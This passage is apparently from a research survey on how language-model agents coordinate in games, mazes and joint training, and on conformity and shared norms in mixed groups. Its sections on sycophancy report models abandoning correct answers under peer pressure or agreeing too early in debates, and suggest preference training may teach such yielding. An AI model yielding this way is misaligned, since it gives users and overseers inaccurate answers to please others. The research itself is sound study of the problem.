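Here n is the number of answers and mⱼ is the number of those answers that are option j. If eight of ten players choose one option and two choose another, the index is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about 0.64. Multiplying the index by the number of options makes questions with different numbers of options comparable. With five options, random choices score about 1, complete agreement scores 5, and the split of eight to two scores 3.2.

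These are the average scores for people, for three Llama models taken together and for two Qwen models taken together:

| Questions and task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam, pick any option** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| **Amsterdam, match the partner** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham, pick any option** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| **Nottingham, match the partner** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

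People agreed far more often when they were trying to match. The models improved only a little, because they already gave similar answers when they had no reason to match. Much of their apparent skill at coordination is therefore similarity, which is less useful with an unfamiliar partner. As a group, seven open models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI did clearly worse than people at matching on the Nottingham questions. Aharon and colleagues report that agreement rises substantially among models from the same family.

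The failures often involved knowledge that people take for granted. When people tried to match each other's choice from Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, they overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, whereas the models split between two answers. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever place came first, a strategy that works only if both players see the list in the same order.

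More reasoning did not help. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B wrote increasingly elaborate justifications but often still chose the first option. A prompt saying that both players came from Nottingham helped much more, with the models choosing Saturday night almost every time and scoring 4.74 out of 5. However, this prompt also changed the partner from another language model to a human, so the city may not account for the whole gain.

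Models that often agree with one another may still fail to match people. When a prompt recommended choosing the option most unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only Canadian place on the list. The models' score was 2.86, nearly the same as people's 2.88, but a model that chooses Ontario will not match a person who chooses Florida.

### A stag hunt with four families

In the stag hunt, the players can see which outcome is best but need to trust each other to reach it. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested a four-player version with Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. They compared this group with groups made up of two same-family pairs, and let some groups exchange one-word messages before choosing. The table shows how often players hunted stag:

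| Group | Without messages (%) | With one-word messages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Four families** | 0.0 | 96.7 |
| **Two same-family pairs** | 52.2 | 100.0 |

The zero came from everyone hunting hare, which is also an equilibrium, so the players' choices matched but produced the worse outcome. Mismatches were more common in the silent groups with same-family pairs, whose payoffs varied widely around an average of 17.9 points. Every player received 30 points when messages let them all hunt stag.

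Hunting stag is riskier in a larger group. Suppose the stag requires all four hunters and, as in the earlier two-player example, hunting it makes sense only if success is at least 75 per cent likely. Each of the three partners must then be about 91 per cent likely to join, since 0.91³ ≈ 0.75. Small doubts about unfamiliar models could therefore make hunting hare the sensible choice.

It is less certain that shared family made the silent pairs choose stag more often. A group drawn from two families has different members from a group drawn from four, so the result could also come from particular models that tend to choose stag. Results for groups of four copies of each model would help separate these explanations.

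Messages work well in a stag hunt because a player who intends to hunt stag does better if the others believe it. They were less useful in a public goods game with punishment, where a player can promise to contribute and then keep its tokens. When the pool was multiplied by 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who announced good intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment.

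With a factor of 4, messages raised contributions from 55 to 100 per cent and the payoff from 457.9 to 480.0. But with four players, that factor returns one token to the giver for every token contributed. Players therefore lose nothing by contributing and face no dilemma, so this result doesn't show that messages can overcome a conflict of interest.

### Two words in one group

Players who meet repeatedly can learn a shared convention instead of guessing one. Saab and Abdallah (2026) tested this with groups of ten agents in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*. In each of 200 rounds, the agents met in pairs and each chose one of ten made-up words. A pair scored if its words matched, and each agent then saw its partner's choice. Agents could see none, three or ten of their past encounters.

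Groups of copies of the same model usually agreed on a word if they had some memory. Copies of the small model Yi-1.5-6B ended in full agreement in 17 of 18 runs with random pairing, and in all 18 when the researchers paired agents that had different preferences. Without memory, no model's copies ended in agreement.

When two Yi agents joined a group of Qwen2.5 and TinyLlama agents, however, the group repeatedly split under three different pairing rules, with eight agents saying "sol" and the two Yi agents saying "vel". With random pairing, a Yi agent meets the other Yi agent in only one round out of nine, so its word doesn't match its partner's in the other eight. Even so, after seeing a different word from another model family, Yi agents adopted it in only 1.5 to 3.0 per cent of cases. The other agents adopted Yi's word in 0.4 to 5.7 per cent of cases.

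Swapping members shows that the make-up of the group caused the failure. Under the four pairing rules that didn't keep similar agents together, groups of Qwen2.5 models in three sizes reached lasting agreement in every run. When Saab and Abdallah replaced two of the Qwen agents with TinyLlama, the groups still agreed under three of those rules. When they used Yi instead, agreement never lasted, even though Yi had succeeded in groups of its own copies. Each combination had only three runs, but the contrast is sharp.

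The models also respond differently to the same evidence. After three records that all showed one word, the Qwen models preferred that word in every test. Yi did so in 15 of 30 tests for "sol" and 22 of 30 for "vel". TinyLlama did so in every test for "sol" and in none for "vel", so its compatibility with Qwen may depend on which word the group favours.

Models from one family can differ too. In the main comparison, copies of Qwen2.5-14B always reached agreement but never kept it through the last 20 rounds, while copies of Qwen2.5-32B always kept it. One likely reason is that the 14B model gives great weight to the latest encounter. When two older records showed one word and the newest showed another, the 14B model preferred the newest word in 91.6 per cent of tests, compared with 25.0 per cent for the 32B model.

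### When copies should choose differently

Similarity is an obstacle in tasks that require a division of labour. In Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), ten copies of a model each guessed a whole number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The copies didn't know one another's guesses or the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

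Suppose ten copies of a model must guess numbers that add up to 53. If every copy guesses 5, the total is 50, and if every copy guesses 6, it is 60. Copies that all adjust in the same way will alternate between these totals forever. To reach 53 with these guesses, three copies must guess 6 and seven must guess 5, but the feedback doesn't show a copy which number to choose.

Qwen3-235B often got stuck in its own reasoning. An agent that had seen 8 produce "too low" and 9 produce "too high" would look for a whole number between them and reread the instructions. It often recognised that other agents might have changed their guesses, but could not work out how. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity". Adding a line that told agents to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered it more than once remedied the problem.

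With this line, groups of Qwen3 agents succeeded in 51 per cent of runs. Giving each agent a different personality raised the rate to 71 per cent, perhaps because it made the copies less alike. Adding an instruction to think about what the others might do lowered the rate to 58 per cent. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so the drop from 71 to 58 per cent could be due to chance.

Riedl calls Qwen3 a reasoning model, but the version listed is Instruct 2507, and *CoopEval* classed a smaller Qwen3 Instruct model as non-reasoning. The looping is therefore weak evidence about the effects of reasoning training, but it does show that a model can fail to act because it accounts for the other players' uncertainty.

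### Mixed teams in a survival game

Longer tasks combine these problems with exploration, planning and a division of roles. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) introduces ALEM, a survival game in which three agents gather resources, make tools and fight. Some tasks require agents to act on the same target at the same moment, while in others one agent starts the task and another must finish it within a short time. The game scores these coordination tasks separately from the base tasks of survival and progress.

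Success at one kind of task did not guarantee success at the other. In the hardest setting, copies of GPT-5.4 earned 11.8 per cent of the possible base reward but 4.2 per cent of the coordination reward, while copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8 per cent of the base reward and 17.5 per cent of the coordination reward.

The researchers then tested six mixed teams and compared each with the average score of its members when they played with their own copies. The differences are in percentage points:

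| Team | Base tasks | Coordination tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-4 E4B, 26B and 31B** | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-31B** | +2.0 | −2.9 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-27B** | +0.5 | −2.2 |
| **GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-27B** | +1.8 | −3.0 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma-4-26B and 31B** | −0.1 | −6.9 |
| **The same three with different roles** | +1.0 | −3.3 |

All six mixed teams earned less coordination reward than their members did with copies of themselves. The average drop was 3.3 points, or about a third. Five of the six did better on the base tasks. An achievement counts for the team as soon as one member unlocks it, so a mixed team can benefit from whichever model is best at each task.

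Uneven ability could lower a mixed team's coordination score even if the models understood each other perfectly. Suppose a task succeeds only if all three agents do their part, and three different models do so independently with probabilities a, b and c. Teams made of three copies of one model then succeed with probabilities a³, b³ and c³. A team with one of each model succeeds with probability abc, which is the geometric mean of those three probabilities and so is never higher than their average.

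This effect seems too small to explain the losses. Teams made up of copies of one model earned 4.2 per cent (GPT-5.4), 8.8 per cent (Gemma-4-31B) and 7.2 per cent (Qwen3.6-27B) of the coordination reward. The average of these scores is 6.7 per cent and the geometric mean is 6.4, but the mixed team earned only about 3.7. This comparison is crude because many tasks need only two agents, but the gap could reflect a real clash in how the models communicate or plan. Tessera and colleagues suggest such a clash but don't test for it directly.

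The paper treats the results for mixed teams as initial evidence. Most of the teams had only ten runs, and the six teams share many of their members. The assignment of roles also affected coordination. The last two rows of the table contain the same models, but making Gemini the miner instead of the warrior raised the coordination score from 5.0 to 8.6 per cent.

Even copies of the same model relied on messages to coordinate. Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3 per cent, while its base score fell only from 13.8 to 11.6. Reducing its reasoning to the lowest setting cut its coordination score to 9.7 per cent. More reasoning didn't help models find a focal point, but it seems to help when they need to plan a sequence of joint actions.

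Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by having one model consult the others and combine their answers, so that the models do not have to coordinate with each other. *Team of Thoughts* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach with models from different families. The system solved 96.0 per cent of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 80.0 per cent for a system in which one model plays several roles. However, the best single model in the team solved 94.7 per cent alone, so most of the advantage over the role-playing system may come from using a stronger model.

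### The collaboration gap

To measure how much working with a partner lowers performance, researchers need a task that a model can also do alone. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) used six-by-six mazes in *The Collaboration Gap*. A model working alone saw either the whole maze or two half-hidden maps that together showed all of it. In a pair, each model saw only one of the two maps, and both had to agree on every move. They could talk freely for up to 50 turns.

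The score is the share of the route completed:

(a − b) / a

where a is the shortest distance from start to goal and b is the distance left at the end. If the route takes eight steps and the pair stops two steps short, the score is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75.

Almost all of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, even when the solo model had to combine the two half-hidden maps. The gap therefore comes largely from having to communicate. In one failed run, the first copy of Grok-3 gave each square's position as (row, column), while the second read it as (column, row). The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so neither copy detected the mismatch.

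The drop was especially large in small models that Davidson and colleagues describe as distilled from larger ones, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Grok-3-mini, which is reportedly not distilled, scored 0.90 when paired with a copy of itself and did better than the larger Grok-3. This suggests that distillation may lose some collaborative skill. But the models also differ in size, data and other training, so the comparison can't show that distillation is the cause.

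Mixed pairs show that the opening message matters:

| Models (A and B) | A starts | B starts | A with its copy | B with its copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o3 and GPT-4.1-mini** | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| **o3 and GPT-4.1** | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| **Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1** | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4** | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

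Letting the stronger model go first usually helps, though it made no difference for o3 and GPT-4.1. When o3 went first, it sent a description of its whole map, a definition of its coordinates and a request for the squares it was missing. When GPT-4.1-mini went first with a vague suggestion to move right, o3 replied in the same style and planned only a step or two ahead.

A strong model can help without staying for the whole task. In another test, o3 wrote only the opening message, and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini then finished the maze. They did substantially better than two copies that started without o3's message. The message gave them a common way to describe the maze, though it couldn't have given them the route because o3 had seen only half the map. o3 helped less when it joined later, especially after a long exchange between the weaker models.

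Models from different families can sometimes coordinate as well as copies of the same model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash started, it and Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher together than either did with a copy of itself, although the uncertainty is large and the advantage over two Geminis may be chance. At the other extreme, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did worse together than with copies of themselves.

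Davidson and colleagues also see signs that models work better with others from their own family. Flash-Lite gained nothing from working with GPT-4.1 but scored 0.61 to 0.71 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of this difference must reflect skill, because Flash is a better partner overall. A same-family advantage can't explain why GPT-4.1-mini scored higher with Flash (0.47 to 0.58) than with GPT-4.1 from its own family (0.42 to 0.50).

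### When the goals themselves differ

The players in the maze shared a goal. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, worked out what happens when two agents take turns improving the same answer but have different goals. One agent, W, wants to bring the answer to w\*, and the other, U, wants to bring it to u\*. Their turns follow

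w(t+1) = u(t) − ηS_W (u(t) − w\*)

u(t+1) = w(t+1) − ηS_U (w(t+1) − u\*)

where w and u are the answers after each agent's turn, and η is the step size. S_W and S_U come from the examples in each agent's prompt and determine how strongly it corrects errors in each direction.

A single number is enough to show how this works. Suppose W wants the number to be 0, U wants it to be 1, and each moves it halfway towards its own goal. Starting from 0, the number goes to 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.65625. In the long run, W's turn gives w = u/2 and U's turn gives u = (w + 1)/2. Substituting one equation into the other gives

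w = (w + 1)/4, so w = 1/3 and u = 2/3

The number keeps moving back and forth between 1/3 and 2/3. Each agent makes a correct move every time, but neither reaches its goal, however many turns they take.

Smaller steps make the number swing less, but the agents still disagree. If each agent moves the number a tenth of the way toward its own target, the number ends up swinging between about 0.47 and 0.53. With very small steps, it stays near an average of the two targets, weighted by how strongly each agent corrects errors. If U corrects errors three times as strongly as W, the number ends up near 3/4.

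One agent can also reach its goal while the other does not. If U moves the number all the way to 1 on each turn while W still moves it halfway to 0, the number is always 1 after U's turn and 1/2 after W's. Cosentino and colleagues show how an agent that knows the other's goal and prompt can construct such an advantage when the answer has many dimensions.

An agent that adapts its goal can instead help the other. Suppose W has just moved the number from 0.8 to 0.4. U can infer without being told that W is aiming for 0, but only if it knows that W always goes halfway. U then sets itself a temporary target of −0.4 and moves halfway there, which brings the number to 0.

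Cosentino and colleagues confirmed the predictions with small trained transformers, and GPT-5-mini behaved consistently with them when the prompt asked it to calculate such steps. Ordinary conversations are very different because nobody knows a model's exact goal or step size. The goals in the experiments also came from prompts rather than from different training. The mathematical model is most useful as a warning that if two agents keep undoing parts of each other's work, extra rounds of revision may produce a stable compromise that looks as if progress has stopped.

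### Training models together

Lessons drawn from practice can make models worse partners. Madmoun and Lahlou had their four models play a series of simpler games before a ten-round public goods game. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons that went into the next prompt. The average payoff in the last game was 153.6 tokens, compared with 211.7 without practice. When neutral advice such as "Consider your options carefully" replaced the lessons, the payoff rose to 251.1. The early games had rewarded defection, so the lessons discouraged cooperation in the last game, where it could work.

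These lessons left the models' weights unchanged. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the weights themselves, using a method called MAGRPO. It extends GRPO, which compares several answers to one problem, to answers that two or more models produce jointly. Each joint answer g gets one reward, and its advantage is

A(g) = R(g) − average R of the group

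If four joint answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4. Training then makes both models more likely to write their parts of the first answer and less likely to write their parts of the last. The models share one reward, so neither gains by improving its own part at the expense of the joint answer.

In the coding experiment, one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B wrote a helper function while another wrote the main function. They could not see each other's work. These are the shares of unit tests that the finished programs passed, first on a standard set of problems and then on a set chosen because the problems can be divided:

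| Method | Standard problems (%) | Divisible problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained pair, working in parallel** | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| **Untrained pair, one after the other** | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| **Jointly trained pair, in parallel** | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| **Jointly trained pair, with error reports** | 68.4 | 75.0 |
| **Single 7B model** | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| **Single 7B model, fine-tuned** | 65.6 | 66.7 |

Joint training raised the parallel pair's score by 19 points on the standard problems and by 31 on the divisible ones. Without error reports, the trained pair scored slightly lower than the fine-tuned single model on the standard problems and 4.5 points higher on the divisible ones. Most of the training gain therefore made up for what the pair lost by dividing the work, but the pair also generated more than twice as many tokens per second as the single model when writing its programs.

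In a writing experiment, the score for paired summaries rose even more, from 23.2 to 94.5 per cent. But that score rewarded suitable lengths, shared vocabulary and linking words, which models can learn to supply without writing a better summary. The unit tests are better evidence because a program has to run correctly to pass them.

In both experiments, the two models began as copies of the same model and trained only with each other. They may have learned to collaborate in general or only with that partner. Liu and colleagues could test this by pairing a trained model with one from another family.

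## Conformity and shared norms in mixed groups

A mixed group can change how its members behave. GPT-4o, for example, contributed less over time when grouped with o1. If such changes are large, tests of a model among its own copies poorly predict how it will behave with other models.

### Conformity, sycophancy and norm adoption

Conformity is moving towards the answer that most of the group has given. Sycophancy is agreement for its own sake, and it can occur with just one partner. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) defines sycophancy in debates between models as excessive agreement in which an agent puts harmony ahead of its assigned task. Norm adoption is a lasting change in which an agent comes to behave as the others usually do.

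Suppose a model answers a question correctly when alone and then sees six others give the same wrong answer. It conforms without being sycophantic if it switches because six matching answers look like good evidence, but it is sycophantic if it would also switch for one partner who objects without giving a reason.

Norm adoption is easy to confuse with retaliation and with responses to incentives. An agent in a town of thieves has adopted a norm if it starts robbing agents who never harmed it, but is retaliating if it robs only the agent who robbed it. An agent is responding to an incentive if it behaves well because a manager can fine it, or if it gives in to an exploitative partner because it gets a better outcome by doing so.

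A model that changes its answer may also still represent its original one internally. *Silent Dissent* (2026) measured how strongly a model's internal activity represented its original premise after it had yielded to its peers, and compared this with agents whose peers had agreed with them. A ratio of 1 means that the premise was equally strong in both cases. The ratio was 1.35 for Qwen3.5-4B, which yielded 8 per cent of the time, and 0.06 for a Llama model that yielded 90 per cent of the time. Two models with yielding rates in between had ratios of 0.35 and 0.45. In the Llama model, however, mentioning an alternative weakened the premise about as much as yielding did, so the low ratio doesn't prove that its peers persuaded it.

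### How preference training could teach a model to yield

Raters may prefer answers that agree with them. Suppose agreement adds an amount a to an answer's reward, and β again sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the odds that the model agrees are

odds after training = odds before × e^(a/β)

If a model agrees with a mistaken user one time in five, its odds of agreeing are 1 to 4, or 0.25. When *a* = 2β, training multiplies those odds by about 7.4, to 1.85, so the model then agrees 65 per cent of the time.

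A model receives other agents' messages as text in its prompt, just as it receives a user's. A model that has learned to go along with what its prompt asserts could therefore yield to other models too. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) proposes roughly this, but only as a plausible mechanism. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) says more firmly that sycophancy is largely a product of RLHF.

Models could also conform without preference training. After five participants have written "I choose B", another B is a likely continuation of the text, even for a base model. Researchers have to compare models before and after preference training to tell whether the training contributes to conformity.

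### Comparisons between training stages

*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma2-9B. Each model first answered a question alone, then saw it again after one to nine other participants had all given the same wrong answer. For factual questions, the researchers counted only those the model had first answered correctly.

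Instruction tuning lowered conformity in all four families. The drop was large in Gemma2 and Llama-3 and small in the other two, which conformed little to begin with. The RLHF explanation predicts the opposite, but this result doesn't refute it, because the tuned versions had been through more than one kind of post-training. Preference training might have raised conformity while supervised fine-tuning lowered it by more.

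Tuned models may also resist conformity because they are more confident in their answers. Zhu and colleagues found that models conformed more on questions where their initial confidence was low. Copying probably explains some of the conformity too. When the other participants gave a random mixture of wrong answers, Llama-3's accuracy barely fell. Replacing the repeated answers with a short summary of what everyone had chosen also reduced conformity. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) argues that most of the conformity in such benchmarks doesn't depend on a speaker.

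*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) also compares models before and after training, in this case further training of instruction-tuned models. Under the hardest opposition from peers, GRPO raised Qwen-14B's resistance score from 54.0 to 57.7 and its score for making good use of peers' input from 13.9 to 16.7. Supervised fine-tuning helped mainly in easy cases. For example, it raised Qwen-7B's resistance score from 81.0 to 100 when peers supported the model's answer and so put little pressure on it to change.

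These two studies show that training changes how much models yield, but neither isolates the effect of preference training. The closest evidence is the earlier finding, from five open model families, that post-training makes models more likely to drop an answer when a user objects. It is still an inference that post-training also makes them yield more to other models.

### How released models respond to a majority

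Most other studies compare finished models. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested 11 of them on 3,299 reasoning questions. Six scripted peers answered first and the model answered last. The conformity rate is

CR = questions right alone but wrong with peers / questions right alone

The rate is the share of questions a model gets right alone but wrong with peers, so a model that gets 200 right alone and then 50 of those wrong with peers has a rate of 25 per cent. In one condition, the peers simply gave a wrong answer. In another, they answered earlier questions correctly and then gave a wrong answer. In a third, they answered earlier questions wrongly and then gave the right answer.

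| Model | Wrong, no history (%) | Right before, wrong now (%) | Wrong before, right now (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2-7B** | 95.3 | 79.4 | 27.5 |
| **Qwen2-72B** | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| **Llama3-8B** | 61.1 | 54.6 | 70.7 |
| **Llama3-70B** | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| **Llama3.1-405B** | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| **Gemma2-27B** | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| **GPT-4o** | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |

The last column contains most of the highest rates. It covers cases where the peers end up giving the answer that the model gave alone and the model abandons that answer anyway, so it doesn't measure conformity in the ordinary sense. Weng and colleagues attribute the change to doubt built up in earlier rounds, which makes it closer to distrust of the group than to yielding.

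The first column supports their finding that larger models are more independent, at least within the Qwen2 and Llama3 series. The later study of twelve open models found no significant link between size and conformity. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found no clear link between capability and conformity either. In its simulated social situations, Llama-3.3-70B conformed 92 per cent of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro 79 per cent and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini 64 per cent. The paper suggests that training methods explain these differences, but it compares only finished models, which differ in many other ways.

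A conformity rate that counts every new mistake could include mistakes caused by confusion. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) largely rules this out. Across 23 models, conformity rose with each increase in peer pressure. When the whole group was wrong, models that abandoned their answers switched to the option the peers had named 83.6 per cent of the time on a general exam and 89.4 per cent of the time on a harder science test. Peers persuaded the models by giving a reason, but not by merely sounding confident. A confident tone did increase conformity in the 2024 models that Zhu and colleagues tested.

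### Majorities from another group

In a mixed group, agents may know which model the others are. *LLMs Trust Their Own* tested whether such labels matter by showing twelve open models a wrong answer from seven scripted peers. With no labels, models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time. These are the rates with three kinds of label:

| Label | Majority from the model's own group (%) | Majority from the other group (%) |
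|---|---|---|
| **Arbitrary colour** | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| **AI or human** | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| **Own family or GPT** | 16.4 | 6.9 |

Conformity rose when the majority came from the model's own family and fell when it came from GPT models, but only the fall was statistically significant. Even a meaningless colour had a strong effect. Models thus discount a majority from outside their group, which protected them here because the majority was always wrong but could do harm when outsiders are right.

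When one outsider gave the correct answer against a majority from the model's own group, the model conformed to the wrong answer 21.4 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent without the outsider. People usually find it much easier to resist a majority when one other person dissents. A developer who adds one model from another family to correct the rest may therefore make them more likely to conform to a wrong answer if the agents can see group labels. Asking models to reason first cut conformity to an unlabelled majority to 6.7 per cent and removed most of the label effects.

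Models followed AI majorities more often than human majorities, the opposite of what we would expect if conformity came from deference learned from users. But they did not discount humans as they discounted other outsiders. The paper suggests this may be because they were trained to defer to people. Another possible reason is that models already assume unlabelled participants are human. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, models gave more weight to claims attributed to human experts than to claims attributed to other language models, though the label "expert" could explain this as well as the label "human".

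### Sycophancy in debates

Models in a debate influence one another, unlike scripted peers, whose answers are fixed. *The Cost of Consensus* describes earlier experiments in which debate lowered accuracy over time as agents dropped correct answers, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. It also reports that the first formal study of sycophancy between agents found that sycophancy makes them agree too early and leaves them less accurate than a single agent.

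*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* controls how sycophantic the debaters and judges are by changing their personas in the prompt. This can show how sycophancy affects a debate, but not whether training caused the sycophancy. Not all debates end in agreement. Members of Qian's committees nearly always kept their original answers, although they were discussing opinion questions, which have no correct answer to converge on.

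### Seven models in one discussion

Members of a group can also start to talk alike. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, recorded 208 group discussions totaling 13,786 messages. The main mixed group contained seven open models, including versions of Llama, GPT-OSS, Qwen and Kimi. They planned a fictional project, usually a food delivery app. The system prompt gave each model only its own neutral name and the others' names.

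Two judge models marked each message for five traits: small talk, comments on the discussion itself, leadership, technical detail and agreement. Each agent's profile lists how often it showed each trait, and the similarity of two profiles a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose one agent leads in 40 per cent of its messages and agrees in 10 per cent, while another does the reverse. Their similarity on these two traits is 0.08/0.17, or about 0.47. Agents that show the traits in the same proportions score 1.

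| Group | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| **Mixed, neutral names** | 0.56 |
| **Mixed, real model names** | 0.77 |
| **Mixed, empty system prompt** | 0.89 |
| **Copies of Llama-3.3-70B** | 0.85 |

The 95 per cent intervals for the first and last rows, 0.48 to 0.65 and 0.80 to 0.89, do not overlap. However, the experiment used copies of only one model, so it is not surprising that they talk alike. Copies of another model might vary more or less.

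El Kandoussi argues that the different profiles emerge from interaction, because only 4.2 per cent of messages showed any trait when agents worked alone, compared with 64.3 per cent in the group. But an agent working alone has no other agent to greet, lead or agree with, so most of the traits could not appear. The test therefore can't show whether the models' habits existed before they interacted.

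The two middle rows are more informative because only the prompt changes. With an empty system prompt, seven differently trained models were about as similar to one another as copies of a single model. Removing only the list of other agents had no effect, and removing only the agent's own name raised similarity to 0.68, which was not significant. Changing the prompt can therefore remove differences in style that come from training.

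Real names made every agent more technical and less inclined to lead or agree. No model became dominant, so the agents were not conforming to a leader. The names also revealed brands and, in some cases, model sizes, and the experiment did not separate their effects. It measured only style, so it doesn't show that the models' opinions converged or that their plans got worse.

### Group size and individual preferences

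A group can settle on a choice that most of its members would not have made alone. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) showed this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. All the agents in a group are copies of one model: QwQ-32B from the Qwen family, Phi-4, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1.

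Running thousands of agents would be expensive, so the researchers first measured how likely a model was to pick each of two words after each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five encounters. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups, repeating the process for eleven pairs of socially sensitive words.

They found three kinds of result. Some groups amplified a preference that their members already had. In others, members with no initial preference nearly always settled on the same word. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" started out neutral, but their groups settled on "African" more and more often as they grew:

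| Agents in the group | Settled on "African" (%) |
|---|---|
| **3** | 59.9 |
| **10** | 72.0 |
| **100** | 98.1 |
| **1,000** | 100 |

In the third kind, the group reversed its members' preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Simple averaging can explain amplification, because chance matters less as a group grows. If each member independently picks a word 55 per cent of the time, that word wins a majority vote about 57 per cent of the time among three members, 84 per cent among 101 and 99.9 per cent among 1,001. But averaging can't reverse a preference unless members respond unevenly to what they see. For example, a model might slightly favour one word at first, yet switch more readily to the other after meeting someone who uses it. TinyLlama showed a similar asymmetry between two made-up words in Saab and Abdallah's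 experiment.

Flint and colleagues describe very large groups with an equation for the share x_k of agents that have memory k:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents that leave state k, and the second counts agents that enter it. Full agreement on either word is a state in which nothing changes. For most models and word pairs, either only one of these states is stable, or both are and the group's starting point determines which one it reaches. A few chance matches early on can lead a small group to the less favoured word, but in a large group these chance effects average out and the result is the same every time.

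The group size at which this happens ranges from 2 to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". The models had nearly the same preferences individually, so testing a single agent would have missed the difference.

Training must contribute to these differences, but the experiment can't show which stage is responsible. Flint and colleagues suggest that individual preferences may come from pretraining text, and that post-training and the prompt probably contribute too. They did not test base models or mixed groups. A mixed group might behave quite differently, since members that respond differently to the same history could prevent agreement, as the two Yi agents did in Saab and Abdallah's groups.

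### Peers and managers in a public goods game

Contributing money to a group reduces an agent's own earnings, whereas choosing a word does not. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested whether cooperative peers can change a model that keeps everything for itself. Five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and got back 0.32 tokens for every token it contributed. The researchers prompted the agents to maximise their own earnings.

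In some groups, one agent was the manager, who could spend tokens to reward or punish the others. Each token the manager spent gave another agent three tokens or took three away. The agents elected a manager every five rounds, unless the researchers had appointed one or rotated the job. The researchers counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100 per cent for cooperation in the basic game although they gave only half of their tokens.

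Qwen Plus never contributed and Grok 3 contributed in 16 per cent of cases when each was grouped with its own copies, without messages or a manager. But when the researchers mixed five of the six model families under an elected manager, every combination had a contribution rate of 99 to 100 per cent. Qwen contributed every time, averaging almost 19 tokens.

Seyedin and colleagues describe this as the contagion of a social norm. Their other experiments show how much of the change needs no cooperative peers:

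| Qwen's situation | Cooperation (%) |
|---|---|
| **Own copies, no messages or manager** | 0 |
| **Own copies, with messages** | 62 |
| **Own copies, with messages and a manager** | 56 to 76 |
| **Four Qwen workers, manager from another family** | 91 to 95 |
| **Other families, with messages and an elected manager** | 100 |

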